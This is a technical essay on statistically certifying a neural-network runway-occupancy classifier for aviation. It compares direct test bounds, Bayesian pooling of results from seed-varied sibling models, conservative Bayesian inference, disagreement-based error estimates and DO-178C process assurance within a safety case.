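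$$\prod_{j=1}^{10}(1-e_j)^{3000}\le \exp(-30{,}000\,\bar e).$$

A result with no failures therefore bounds the average error rate of these ten models at about 1 in 10,000. The bound for any one of them is ten times weaker. Nine of the models could be perfect while the tenth fails on 1 in 1,000 cases, and the tenth would still have a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 of its cases.

If the fielded model is an eleventh one, the developer ran none of the 30,000 cases on it. The results also don't bound the average failure rate across seeds. Suppose one seed in twenty produces a model that fails on 10% of cases and the rest produce perfect models. The average failure rate is then 0.5%, fifty times the limit of 1 in 10,000, but ten runs will probably include no bad seed, and then all 30,000 cases pass. To bound the average at 1 in 10,000 without further assumptions, the developer would have to train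 a new network for every case.

Pooling would also reverse the low-sun result, even though 20,000 of the 22,000 pooled tests were on other models and all of them used the same 2,000 images. The ten siblings made 600 errors in 20,000 tests, and adding the fielded model's 90 in 2,000 gives 690 in 22,000, or 3.1%. The binomial formula would put the upper bound at about 3.3%, well within the limit.

### Weighing the two kinds of evidence

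A hierarchical statistical model uses the sibling results without treating them as tests of the fielded model. Its first layer represents how true error varies across models trained with different seeds, and its second represents the noise in measuring each model's error on a finite test set.

Let $e$ be the fielded model's true error and $x$ its test-set error. The siblings predict that $e$ follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $A$. Given $e$, the test result $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $e$ and variance $v$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $e$ after the test is proportional to

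$$\exp\left[-\frac{(e-m)^2}{2A}-\frac{(x-e)^2}{2v}\right].$$

The density peaks where $(e-m)/A=(x-e)/v$. Solving for $e$ gives

$$\hat e=w\,x+(1-w)\,m,\qquad w=\frac{A}{A+v},$$

and the remaining variance is $Av/(A+v)$. The fielded model's own test gets more weight when the test is precise (small $v$) or when the siblings differ widely (large $A$).

For low sun, $m$ is 3.0% and $A$ is 1.52 squared percentage points, the sum of three sources of uncertainty. The between-seed spread of 1.14 points contributes 1.30, having only ten siblings contributes $1.2^2/10=0.14$, and chance variation in the images that the siblings shared contributes $0.27^2=0.07$. The table compares the actual test with a smaller one that has the same error rate.

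| Low sun, limit 4% | 90 errors in 2,000 | 9 errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the test noise, $v$ | 0.21 | 2.15 |
| Weight on the fielded model's own test | 88% | 41% |
| Combined estimate | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 95% range | 3.5% to 5.2% | 1.8% to 5.5% |
| Probability that the true error is below 4% | 23% | 66% |

The sibling evidence barely changes the estimate when the direct test uses 2,000 images, but lowers it below the limit when the test uses 200. Neither column comes near 95% confidence, but a developer with a poor model and good siblings still has an incentive to test less, because the model then looks better. An assessor can remove this incentive by fixing a minimum size for the direct test beforehand.

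The two sources get equal weight when $v=A$, at about 280 images. Ten trained siblings therefore provide about as much information about the fielded model as testing it on 280 labelled low-sun images. Even unlimited siblings would match only about 330 images, because the between-seed variance of 1.30 would remain.

In ordinary light, the siblings get much more weight, 60%, because their estimated between-seed spread is only 0.03 points. This makes $A$ about 0.0054, compared with 0.0081 for the noise in the fielded model's own 10,000 images. The siblings provide as much information as testing the fielded model on about 15,000 images. The combined estimate is 0.81%, and the upper bound falls from 0.98% to 0.90%. Whether direct data are scarce therefore depends on both the number of images and how much the siblings differ.

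### How the combined estimate can fail

The calculation assumes that the fielded model is exchangeable with its siblings. If it isn't, $m$ may be the wrong centre.

Assuming a normal curve is also risky, because it gives very bad seeds almost no probability. Suppose the fielded model got 24 of 200 low-sun images wrong, or 12%. The formula would estimate its error at 5.0%, because under that curve bad luck with the images is more likely than a model so far from its siblings. But a model with a true error of 5% would make at least that many mistakes less than once in 10,000 tests. When the direct result and the sibling prediction conflict this much, the assessor should drop the sibling prediction and investigate.

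Ten runs also leave the spread uncertain. The 95% interval for the low-sun standard deviation is 0.83 to 2.19 points. Across that interval, the estimate for the 200-image test varies from 3.4% to 4.1%, a range that includes the limit. The estimate for the 2,000-image test varies only from 4.1% to 4.4%.

With very few errors, the normal formula for test noise fails. If the model made no errors in 200 images, the estimated noise would be zero and the combined estimate would be 0%. A beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, avoids this. Using one with the same mean and variance is equivalent to adding about 190 images with 5.7 errors to the fielded model's own test. The combined estimate for no errors in 200 is then 1.5%, and the estimates for the two tests in the table are 4.4% and 3.8%.

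Testing all the models on the same images causes a subtler error. If the images happen to be easy, they make both the siblings and the fielded model look better than they are, so the two sources of evidence are no longer independent. Had the developer tested the fielded model on the siblings' 10,000 ordinary images, the formula would have given a standard deviation of 0.057 points, when the correct figure is about 0.071. The harm is greater if the images are unrepresentative, for example because they all come from one airport. The test may then give similar figures for every model, all of them wrong for the rest of the world, and fresh images from the same airport wouldn't reveal the problem.

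### Claims from a few stated beliefs

The hierarchical model needs a complete distribution for the fielded model's error, and ten results can't establish the tails of that distribution. Researchers at the Centre for Software Reliability in London have developed an alternative for safety-critical software, called conservative Bayesian inference. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), an early paper, starts from the observation that nobody can be certain of a reliability claim, largely because knowledge is limited. In this method, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify. The analyst then considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs and reports the least favourable conclusion.

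Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and the researchers imagined a manufacturer aiming to be a hundred times safer. They asked how many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

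Let $\epsilon$ be the manufacturer's goal, $p$ the human rate and $\theta$ the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the cars meet the goal. After a clean record, the least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. Among cars that meet the goal, those at $\epsilon$ are the least likely to produce a clean record. Among cars that are worse than human drivers, those barely above $p$ are the most likely to. Each clean mile multiplies the odds in favour of the cars by about $e^{p-\epsilon}$, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the number of miles is

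$$n\approx\frac{\ln\big(19(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p-\epsilon}.$$

This comes to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%. The classical zero-failure bound, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million. So a conservative method can require less testing than the classical one, but only if the assessor can justify the 90% prior confidence. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal $\epsilon$, because the stated beliefs give no reason to expect anything better.

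The choice of prior can affect the amount of testing required more than a failure does. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many demands (occasions when the software has to act) a program must handle before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 4,602 demands without a failure. A conservative calculation that uses only three of that prior's probabilities requires 46,861. With one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

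Siblings might supply the prior belief. A fielded model that is exchangeable with its ten siblings has a one in eleven chance of being worse than all of them. If every sibling had an error rate below 1 in 100,000, an assessor could therefore reasonably start with about 91% confidence that the fielded model does too. Showing that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000 would then take about 7,100 error-free cases instead of 30,000. But establishing the siblings' error rates would take about 300,000 error-free cases for each of them, so testing the fielded model directly takes far fewer cases overall.

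The exchange makes more sense when the other systems have already been in use, unlike siblings trained only for comparison. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) combines evidence of a program's failure-free operation with the same evidence for earlier products of its development process. The paper distinguishes the probability that one program fails from the probability that the process produces an imperfect program. An assessor can learn about the first by watching the program handle many demands, but needs evidence from many programs to learn about the second.

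The method suits systems that almost never fail, and the runway classifier isn't one of them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the classifier's ordinary error is at most 0.9% and certain that it is at least 0.1%. A prior that puts all of that 90% probability at exactly 0.1% fits those beliefs. The 82 observed errors nearly rule out an error of 0.1%, so almost all the probability moves to the remaining 10% of the prior, which may lie just above the 1% limit. The worst-case confidence that the classifier meets the limit is then close to zero, even though it passed the binomial test. The assessor could avoid this only by justifying more detailed beliefs.

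Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one claim can give an optimistic answer to another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a less detailed failure log can also produce an optimistic answer. They studied a classifier that can raise false alarms or miss dangers, assuming that its total error rate can't fall below some minimum. If the log identifies a single failure as a false alarm, for example, worst-case confidence drops to zero and no amount of failure-free operation restores it. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite amount of failure-free operation restores confidence. They call this stronger claim from a less informative log dangerously optimistic. Failure-free operation can also restore confidence with the detailed log if the assessor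 can justify a separate minimum for each kind of mistake. For the runway classifier, the log should distinguish missed aircraft from false alarms.

### What a formal proof covers

A verifier can sometimes prove a property of a network instead of estimating it from a sample. The proof is calculated from the network's weights, so it applies only to those weights.

A single-layer model shows why. Suppose it computes the score $\sum_i a_i z_i+b$ from pixel values $z_i$ and answers "occupied" if the score is positive. Changing every pixel by at most $\delta$ can change the score by at most $\delta\sum_i|a_i|$. If the score is further from zero than that, no such change can alter the answer. With $\delta=0.01$, a score of 1.2 and weights whose absolute values add up to 100, the largest possible change is 1.0, so the proof succeeds. A sibling might give the same image the same score but have weights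 whose absolute values add up to 130. The largest possible change is then 1.3, so some allowed change to the pixels may flip its answer.

Real verifiers have to follow such limits through many layers, but their results depend on the weights in the same way, so a proof for a sibling doesn't apply to the fielded model. Compressing or converting the fielded model also changes the calculation, so the developer needs to verify the version that will be installed. A proof applies to every sibling only if the property holds whatever the weights are. For example, if fixed code after the network limits its output to a certain range, every sibling's output stays within that range.

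A proof of this kind also does not establish the model's error rate. It guarantees that the answer stays the same near a particular image, but that answer may be wrong. A developer who wants to claim that the guarantee covers 90% of images in service has to run the verifier on a fresh sample of them and compute a binomial bound on the share for which it holds.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

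Labelled low-sun images are scarce, but cameras can collect many unlabelled ones. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two siblings disagree on new images about as often as each is wrong, which suggests that their disagreement rate could be used to estimate error without labels.

There is no general reason for the two rates to match. In a problem with two classes, models A and B disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so

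$$\text{disagreement}=\mathrm{err}(A)+\mathrm{err}(B)-2\,\Pr(\text{both wrong}).$$

If both models have an error rate of 3%, they could disagree on between 0% of images, if they make identical mistakes, and 6%, if they have no mistakes in common. Their disagreement rate equals their error rate only if they share half of their mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the balance holds on average over seeds if the siblings are class-wise calibrated, which is also the condition for using the shortcut to estimate test-set noise. When calibration is imperfect, a measure of the miscalibration bounds the gap between the two averages.

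They tested the idea on networks trained with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between the two networks | Average test error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Starting weights and training data | 33.6% | 34.8% |

For networks that shared their training data, as siblings do, disagreement underestimated test error by about a tenth. In other experiments with such networks, test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement. A ratio of 1.3 would be a serious problem for a requirement with little margin, since a disagreement of 3.5% would then mean an error of over 4.5%.

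The equality sometimes held when networks were trained on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested on another. If the networks had been pre-trained on a large photo collection, it held approximately for all but three combinations of training and test style. Two of the three exceptions involved training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches. A developer could not have identified the exceptions from the unlabelled pictures.

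The main objection in Kirsch and Gal (2022), *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, is that checking calibration under new conditions requires labelled images from those conditions, and anyone who has them can measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal call the argument circular. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that needing labels would defeat the purpose, but they think developers may be able to assume calibration on data like the training data.

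Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration stays constant. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on its test set and on a related collection that includes images from another source. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on the related collection. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the images where an assessor most needs it. Still, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The empirical connection seems real, but the calibration theory doesn't fully explain it.

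Even a perfect match would hold only for the average over seeds, so it would not identify a fielded model that is worse than its siblings. It would also not reveal faults that they all share. Suppose every runway sibling misreads the same 2.5% of low-sun images because of glare, and each makes mistakes of its own on another 0.5%. Each sibling's error is 3%, but any two disagree on at most 1% of images.

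High disagreement is more informative, because whenever two models give different answers, at least one is wrong. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least the disagreement rate, whether or not the models are calibrated. If the fielded model and a sibling disagree on more than 8% of low-sun images, at least one of them exceeds the 4% limit. The developer can run this check on unlabelled images from every new camera or season, then spend its labelling budget on the images where the models differ. The final test still needs a random sample, because those images alone would give a biased estimate of the error rate.

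## Placing variance reports in a safety case and comparing them with DO-178C process assurance

The runway assessor has the fielded model's own test results and a variance report, which gives the siblings' mean error and spread. The assurance that aviation authorities have used to approve software since 1982 includes more testing of the delivered program than its reputation suggests. It also depends partly on how companies developed the software, so a developer may present the variance report as more evidence of that kind.

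### How DO-178C works

Authorities certify a complete aircraft or engine, never software on its own, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems. The manufacturer works out what could happen if each function failed. The worst outcome for each function determines the level of its software, and the level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developer has to meet. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the numbers of objectives for levels A to D, and Rushby gives the failure rates.

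| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate of that effect, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | may be higher | 26 |
| E | None | no limit | 0 |

The maximum acceptable rate of catastrophic failures can be derived from a fleet's flight hours and the number of failure conditions on each aircraft. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then each condition must occur less than about once in a billion hours to keep the expected number of catastrophic failures across the fleet below one.

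An objective states what the developer must achieve but not how. The developer writes plans, requirements, a design, code and tests, and records which requirement each piece of code and each test serves. For some objectives, someone outside the development team must do the checking. Under configuration control, the developer assigns a version to every document, source file and tool and records each change, so an inspector can tell which version of the program a test result belongs to. Quality assurance staff audit the project against its plans. In the United States, engineers employed by the developer and approved by the aviation authority do much of the oversight.

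Under DO-178C, developing software to a level does not imply a failure rate for it, and safety assessors can't use levels as they use hardware failure rates. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, quote this rule from the previous edition, DO-178B. Hardware parts wear out at random, so engineers can measure how often they fail, whereas software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design. Testing before release can generally demonstrate software failure rates of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per hour. Habli and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a rate of one in a billion per hour would take a billion hours on a single test rig, or 114,155 years.

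Avionics developers rely on process evidence partly because the tests they would need are impossible. That reason doesn't apply to the runway classifier. Its limits are 1% and 4% of images, and a developer can test those directly with a few thousand images.

### The product evidence inside DO-178C

Many of the activities DO-178C prescribes examine the program that will fly, so the common description of it as process evidence alone is only half right. Developers have to test the executable code against its requirements, and at level A those tests must meet a standard called modified condition/decision coverage.

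Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the runway is occupied and the aircraft is below 500 feet. The tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false in turn. Rushby points out that this rule makes testing thorough and also means the requirements have to be about as detailed as the code, because developers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Any branch that no requirement explains shows up as untested.

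An inspector with a level A file therefore has test results for the same program that the aircraft will carry. The equivalent for the runway classifier is the deployed model's result of 82 errors in 10,000 images. The sibling models' results have no equivalent in the file, because nobody built and tested ten other versions of the flight software.

Code coverage is much less informative for a neural network than for conventional software. The program runs nearly the same arithmetic for every image, so a single image can exercise almost all of the code. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and no written requirement corresponds to an individual weight. A developer could meet every DO-178C objective for the code that runs the network and still not know how often the network is wrong.

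### Three readings of a variance report

A developer could offer the report as evidence that the team followed its training process, but it provides only a partial check. If the fielded model scores far outside its siblings' range, somebody may have used the wrong data or settings, which a signed checklist might not reveal. Close agreement, however, doesn't show that the team followed its plan. Suppose the plan requires two people to label every image, but one person labelled them all and marked aircraft waiting at the runway's edge as "clear". All eleven models learn from the same labels, so the spread may stay just as small. An assessor would find the lapse in the labelling records, if anywhere. A wide spread doesn't indicate misconduct either, since some procedures give variable results however carefully people follow them.

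The report makes more sense as a measurement of what the process yields, because its mean and spread estimate that. Conventional software has no equivalent, since a company writes its flight-control program once and nobody knows what the same team would have produced on a second attempt. In this respect a variance report is better than ordinary process evidence, which can show that people followed a process but not what else the process might have produced.

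The objection is that the authority is approving one model, not the procedure's yield. Judging by the ten siblings, about 78% of models from this procedure would meet the low-sun limit, but every aircraft in the fleet will carry the same model, which either meets the limit or doesn't. The measurement also applies only to a single training set, and ten runs provide little evidence about rare bad seeds.

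A third possibility is to treat the report as evidence about the fielded model itself. If the fielded model is exchangeable with its siblings, meaning that nothing sets it apart from them, they provide as much information about it as testing it on roughly 15,000 images in ordinary light, or 280 in low sun. But this argument requires an assumption about how the developer trained and chose the model, while testing the weights file directly does not.

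The report is therefore best treated as a measurement of the training procedure. It is evidence about the product only if the developer also argues for exchangeability. The safety case should present that argument as a separate step so that an assessor can reject it without rejecting the measurement.

### Could a training pipeline earn the trust given to a qualified tool?

DO-178C lets developers skip some checks of a tool's output if they qualify the tool, which means showing that it can be trusted. The standard example is a compiler, which translates source code into an executable program. According to Rushby, developers usually leave compilers unqualified, which is one reason they must test the executable code so extensively. With a qualified compiler, they might be able to replace some of that testing with analysis of the source code.

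DO-330, the companion document on tool qualification, defines five levels of rigour. The strictest apply to tools that could put an error into the flight software. A tool that can only miss an error has lighter requirements, but DO-178C raises them if the developer uses the tool to justify skipping other checks.

A training pipeline produces the weights used on the aircraft, so it could put an error into the product. The best argument for trusting the pipeline comes from the ordinary-light results. If every seed gives nearly the same error rate, an assessor who has tested ten models learns little from testing an eleventh. After a hundred models from the same pipeline have all tested well within the limit, testing the next one could look like a formality.

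Repeatable output can still be wrong, as when a compiler mistranslates the same instruction every time. Someone qualifying a compiler can find that fault because the programming language's definition determines what any program should do. No specification determines the right weights for a collection of runway images, so the weights must be tested to find out whether they are good enough, and qualification was supposed to make that test unnecessary.

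The runway pipeline's stability also disappears in low sun, and its developer would have to find every such condition before anyone could rely on the pipeline without testing its output. Skipping the tests would save little anyway, because the classifier's ordinary-light test needs 10,000 labelled images and little computing. Qualifying a compiler, by contrast, can pay for itself over many programs.

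Qualification suits some individual parts of the pipeline better. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to document what credit they seek from the training environment and to qualify it accordingly. A program that converts the weights for the aircraft's computer has a clear requirement, since the converted model must give the same answers as the original within a stated tolerance. The script that counts errors is a verification tool, and a bug in it could hide a bad model. Agreement among seeds doesn't make either program more trustworthy, since a faulty script, for example, would miscount errors in the same way for every sibling.

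Stable results across seeds could therefore justify a smaller direct test of the deployed model, as the combined estimates for ordinary light suggest, but they could not justify skipping the test.

### The dispute over process evidence

Software engineers were arguing about the value of a good process long before anyone proposed certifying neural networks. Habli and colleagues describe a large inductive gap between evidence that developers followed a rigorous process and the failure rate that a safety function requires, meaning that the evidence falls well short of establishing that the software achieves that rate. They cite an assessment by the safety engineer John McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider his findings conclusive.

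They want to keep process evidence because they think a rigorous process gives people reason to trust its outputs, such as test results and proofs. But the argument connecting those outputs to the specific product's safety functions is missing, and they want developers to write it down.

Habli and colleagues also distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to limited knowledge. The spread between seeds is aleatoric. Once the developer freezes the weights, the remaining uncertainty is epistemic, and testing the frozen model reduces it.

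Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010), in *On Software Certification*, are more hostile to process evidence. They compare certifying software with certifying baby walkers. A regulator who wants to know whether a baby walker tips over measures the force needed to tip it, and is very unlikely to audit the manufacturer's development process. Yet regulators judge the software in a pacemaker mainly by generic process standards. Wassyng and colleagues liken this to a murder trial with only circumstantial evidence. They argue that a guarantee based on process is statistical and covers all the products together, not any individual one.

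That describes a variance report almost exactly, except that the runway developer has calculated the statistics, which are hypothetical for ordinary software. Calculating them makes the guarantee more precise, but it is still about all the models together.

Wassyng and colleagues also explain why software engineers settled for judging processes. The engineers have no agreed measures of dependability, and they can't test a program completely. Passing two similar tests often shows that a bridge can handle the cases in between, but it doesn't show this for a program. Classifiers share the last two problems but have an agreed measure, the error rate. In that respect, the runway classifier is easier to evaluate as a product than most of the software in the dispute.

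Their main example of a more product-focused approach is the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, whose software-controlled shutdown systems came up for licensing in 1988. The regulator demanded mathematical proofs that the code met its requirements, and the operator delivered more than twenty large binders of them. Such proofs need a complete specification, and nobody can write one for what an occupied runway looks like. Product tests have limits too. Canada eventually banned baby walkers, even though specific tests for them existed, because the problem was the idea of the product. Similarly, 10,000 test images can show that a classifier meets a 1% limit, but not that 1% is low enough.

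Rushby takes the practical success of DO-178B more seriously. When he wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft have since crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software did what its requirements specified, which fits Rushby's observation that essentially all flight software failures come from wrong requirements and none from programming errors.

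Rushby doubts that the written process deserves all the credit, because aviation also investigates every accident and revises its rules accordingly. Passenger aircraft are much alike and change slowly, a small number of experienced companies write most of the software, and the aircraft manufacturers have traditionally watched their suppliers closely. He concludes that DO-178B seems to work rather well, but that nobody knows exactly how well, or why.

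Much of that support is missing for training pipelines. Their methods change quickly, and they have no comparable history of accident investigations. Their nearest equivalent of a wrong requirement is an unrepresentative training set, which models trained with different seeds all share. DO-178C's good record does not justify trusting a training procedure just because its results are stable across seeds.

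### The probability that software has no faults

Moving from level B to level A of DO-178C adds only two objectives, although the tolerable failure rate falls a hundredfold, and the objectives concern correctness, not rates. To explain this, Rushby and colleagues argue that extra assurance makes people more confident in one fixed claim, that the software has no faults capable of causing a serious failure.

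Let $p$ be the probability that the software is free of such faults, and $f$ the probability that it fails on any one demand, such as a flight, if it does have them. Fault-free software never fails, so the probability of surviving $n$ independent demands is

$$P(n)=p+(1-p)(1-f)^n.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but the first doesn't depend on $n$. If assurance justifies a $p$ of 99%, the chance that the whole fleet never suffers such a failure is at least 99%, however many flights it makes. Evidence about correctness can therefore support a claim about failure over an aircraft type's entire life, which no feasible test could establish.

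Certifiers also want some protection in case the software does have faults, and failure-free experience provides it. After $r$ demands without a failure, the probability of reaching a total of $n$ is

$$\frac{p+(1-p)(1-f)^n}{p+(1-p)(1-f)^r}.$$

Nobody knows $f$, so the analyst uses the least favourable value. With $p$ at 90% and $r$ equal to a tenth of $n$, the worst case is 92.9%, a little above the guaranteed 90%. Flight tests before certification might provide 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million by the time Rushby and colleagues wrote. If each prediction covers up to ten times the flights already made, 1,000 flights support a prediction up to 10,000 and, once flown, those support one up to 100,000, and so on. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping. They argue that a certifier needs confidence only in the next six months, when the fleet is still small,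 and will have more experience to draw on after that.

They proposed the theory as a hypothesis still to be tested. The value of $p$ is hard to estimate. In his earlier article, Rushby suggested that recent aircraft software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If system testing implicitly keeps the failure probability of faulty software below 1 in 1,000, then level A assurance may show only that the probability of a fault is below about 1 in 10,000. That is much weaker than the one in a billion that people might infer from the level.

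The fielded runway classifier made 82 mistakes in 10,000 images, so $p$ is zero and the argument fails. With an error rate of 0.8% and independent images, the formula reduces to $0.992^n$. The chance of classifying 100 images in a row correctly is 45%, and for 1,000 images it is 0.03%. More careful development doesn't stop this chance from approaching zero as $n$ grows unless it eliminates errors altogether.

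A developer could try to repair the argument by redefining a fault as an error rate above the limit, but then the first term of the formula would no longer be constant. A model that exactly meets a 1% limit has only a 37% chance of getting 100 images right. The redefinition would, however, let the developer use the siblings to estimate $p$, the share of models that meet the limit. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that met a group of objectives and guess how many would ever fail. A developer with enough computing could train 100 siblings and count how many meet the limit.

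Rushby contrasts aviation with the nuclear industry, where regulators assume that protection software has faults and require extensive random testing to bound how often it fails. An assessor has to treat a neural network the same way.

The fault-freeness argument can still apply to conventional code around the network. Rushby discusses monitors, which are simple programs that check a more complicated system and signal the rest of the aircraft to ignore it when it breaks a safety rule. If a monitor has some probability of being perfect, the failure probability of the two together is the system's failure probability times the probability that the monitor is imperfect. A monitor can't check every answer of the runway classifier, because it would have to determine whether the runway is occupied, which is the classifier's own task. But it can calculate the sun's height from the date, time and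 position, and switch the classifier off when the sun is low.

Suppose assurance shows that this cut-off has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The classifier is wrong on 4.5% of low-sun images, so the chance of a wrong answer getting through on a low-sun image is at most 0.0045%, or about 1 in 22,000. The cut-off is perfect only if it meets the requirements that the developer should have written. If reflections from a wet runway confuse the network when the sun is higher, the cut-off is imperfect even if its code contains no mistakes. The cut-off also leaves the aircraft without the classifier around sunrise and sunset.

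### Programs as draws from a population

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model that treats a program as a random draw from all the programs a development process might have produced. They wanted to know how often two programs would fail together if separate teams wrote them from the same specification.

Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on input $x$. This is the difficulty of the input. The average program's failure rate is $\mathrm{E}[\theta(X)]$, where $X$ is an input drawn at random from those met in use. On a given input, two independently drawn programs both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so over all inputs the probability is

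$$\mathrm{E}[\theta(X)^2]=\big(\mathrm{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[\theta(X)].$$

The first term on the right is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than this, even if the teams had no contact.

In ordinary light, two runway siblings that each make about 80 errors in 10,000 images would share less than one error if their errors were unrelated. If class-wise calibration holds, they share about 40, nearly all because of the variance in difficulty.

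Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs from two different processes, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

$$\mathrm{E}[\theta_A(X)\,\theta_B(X)]=\mathrm{E}[\theta_A(X)]\,\mathrm{E}[\theta_B(X)]+\mathrm{Cov}[\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)].$$

If the inputs that are hard for process A are easy for process B, the covariance is negative, and programs from the two processes fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Siblings all come from one process, so the Eckhardt–Lee model applies to them. A classifier that uses infrared images might have a different difficulty function, especially in low sun.

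For conventional software, the population of possible programs is largely a thought experiment, because hardly anyone can afford to have the same program written dozens of times. With neural networks, a developer can sample this population by training with different seeds. Counting how many of the ten sibling models misclassify each image gives a rough estimate of how difficult that image is. These counts are more useful than a mean and a spread because they show where the training procedure tends to produce errors.

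Even if we knew the difficulty function perfectly, we would not know which program the developer drew. Suppose half of all seeds produce models that fail on the same 8% of low-sun images and the other half produce models that never fail. The average error rate on low-sun images is 4%, but each model's rate is either 8% or zero.

### What European guidance asks about stability

EASA's concept paper has separate objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. For the learning algorithm, the applicant analyses how disturbances during development affect the result. EASA lists changes to the training data, such as replaced examples, added noise and labelling errors, and says applicants may also consider other sources, including random initialisation. Multi-seed evidence belongs under this objective, but the runway models trained with different seeds all used the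 same data, so they address only the optional part.

A trained model is stable in EASA's sense if small disturbances of its input, such as sensor noise, don't have undue effects on its output. The applicant has to verify this across all the model's intended operating conditions. Further objectives cover its performance on test data, its robustness in adverse conditions such as fog or snow, and whether conversion for the aircraft's computer has altered its properties. All of these objectives concern one set of weights, so showing that ten models trained with other seeds are stable would satisfy none of them. A developer who writes that "stability has been demonstrated" should specify which kind of stability they mean.

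EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. Comments on the paper's proposed successor closed on August 12, 2026. The agency has also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act.

EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, and SAE International, an American engineering organisation, are writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for aeronautical products that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31. For now, a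 developer can't claim compliance with it and has to agree with the authority on how to treat the network.

### The runway argument in words

A safety case states the argument that links evidence to safety, which certification by standards leaves mostly implicit. This lets an assessor challenge individual steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the argument is good. Rushby mentions an independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft that found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

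For the invented runway classifier, the top claim might be that the installed classifier is acceptably safe in stated conditions as one input to a runway warning system. The following claims would have to support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Position in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates below 1% in ordinary light and 4% in low sun are low enough | Safety assessment of the whole warning system, including what the crew does when the classifier is wrong | Still to be shown |
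| The installed weights are the tested weights | Matching digital fingerprints, and a comparison of answers before and after any conversion | Easy to check |
| The test images represent those met in service | Sampling plan covering airports, seasons and cameras | Still to be shown |
| The fielded model errs on fewer than 1% of ordinary images | 82 errors in 10,000 fresh images, with an upper bound of 0.98% | Supported, narrowly |
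| The fielded model errs on fewer than 4% of low-sun images | 90 errors in 2,000 fresh images | Not supported |
| The conventional code around the network is correct | Records and test results under DO-178C | Still to be shown |
| The training procedure gives similar error rates in ordinary light whatever the seed | Variance report | Supported for this training set, as far as ten runs can show |

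The variance report appears only in the last row, where it helps to answer EASA's question about the learning algorithm. It also makes the fielded model's ordinary-light result more credible, because 0.82% is close to what the procedure usually gives. A developer who can also establish exchangeability may add a step from this row to the ordinary-light claim and lower the upper bound from 0.98% to 0.90%, but the claim does not depend on that step.

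Putting the report in the low-sun row would be misleading. A hurried reader who saw the siblings' mean of 3.0% beside the fielded model's 4.5% might conclude that the evidence was mixed, although only the 4.5% is for the model in the claim.

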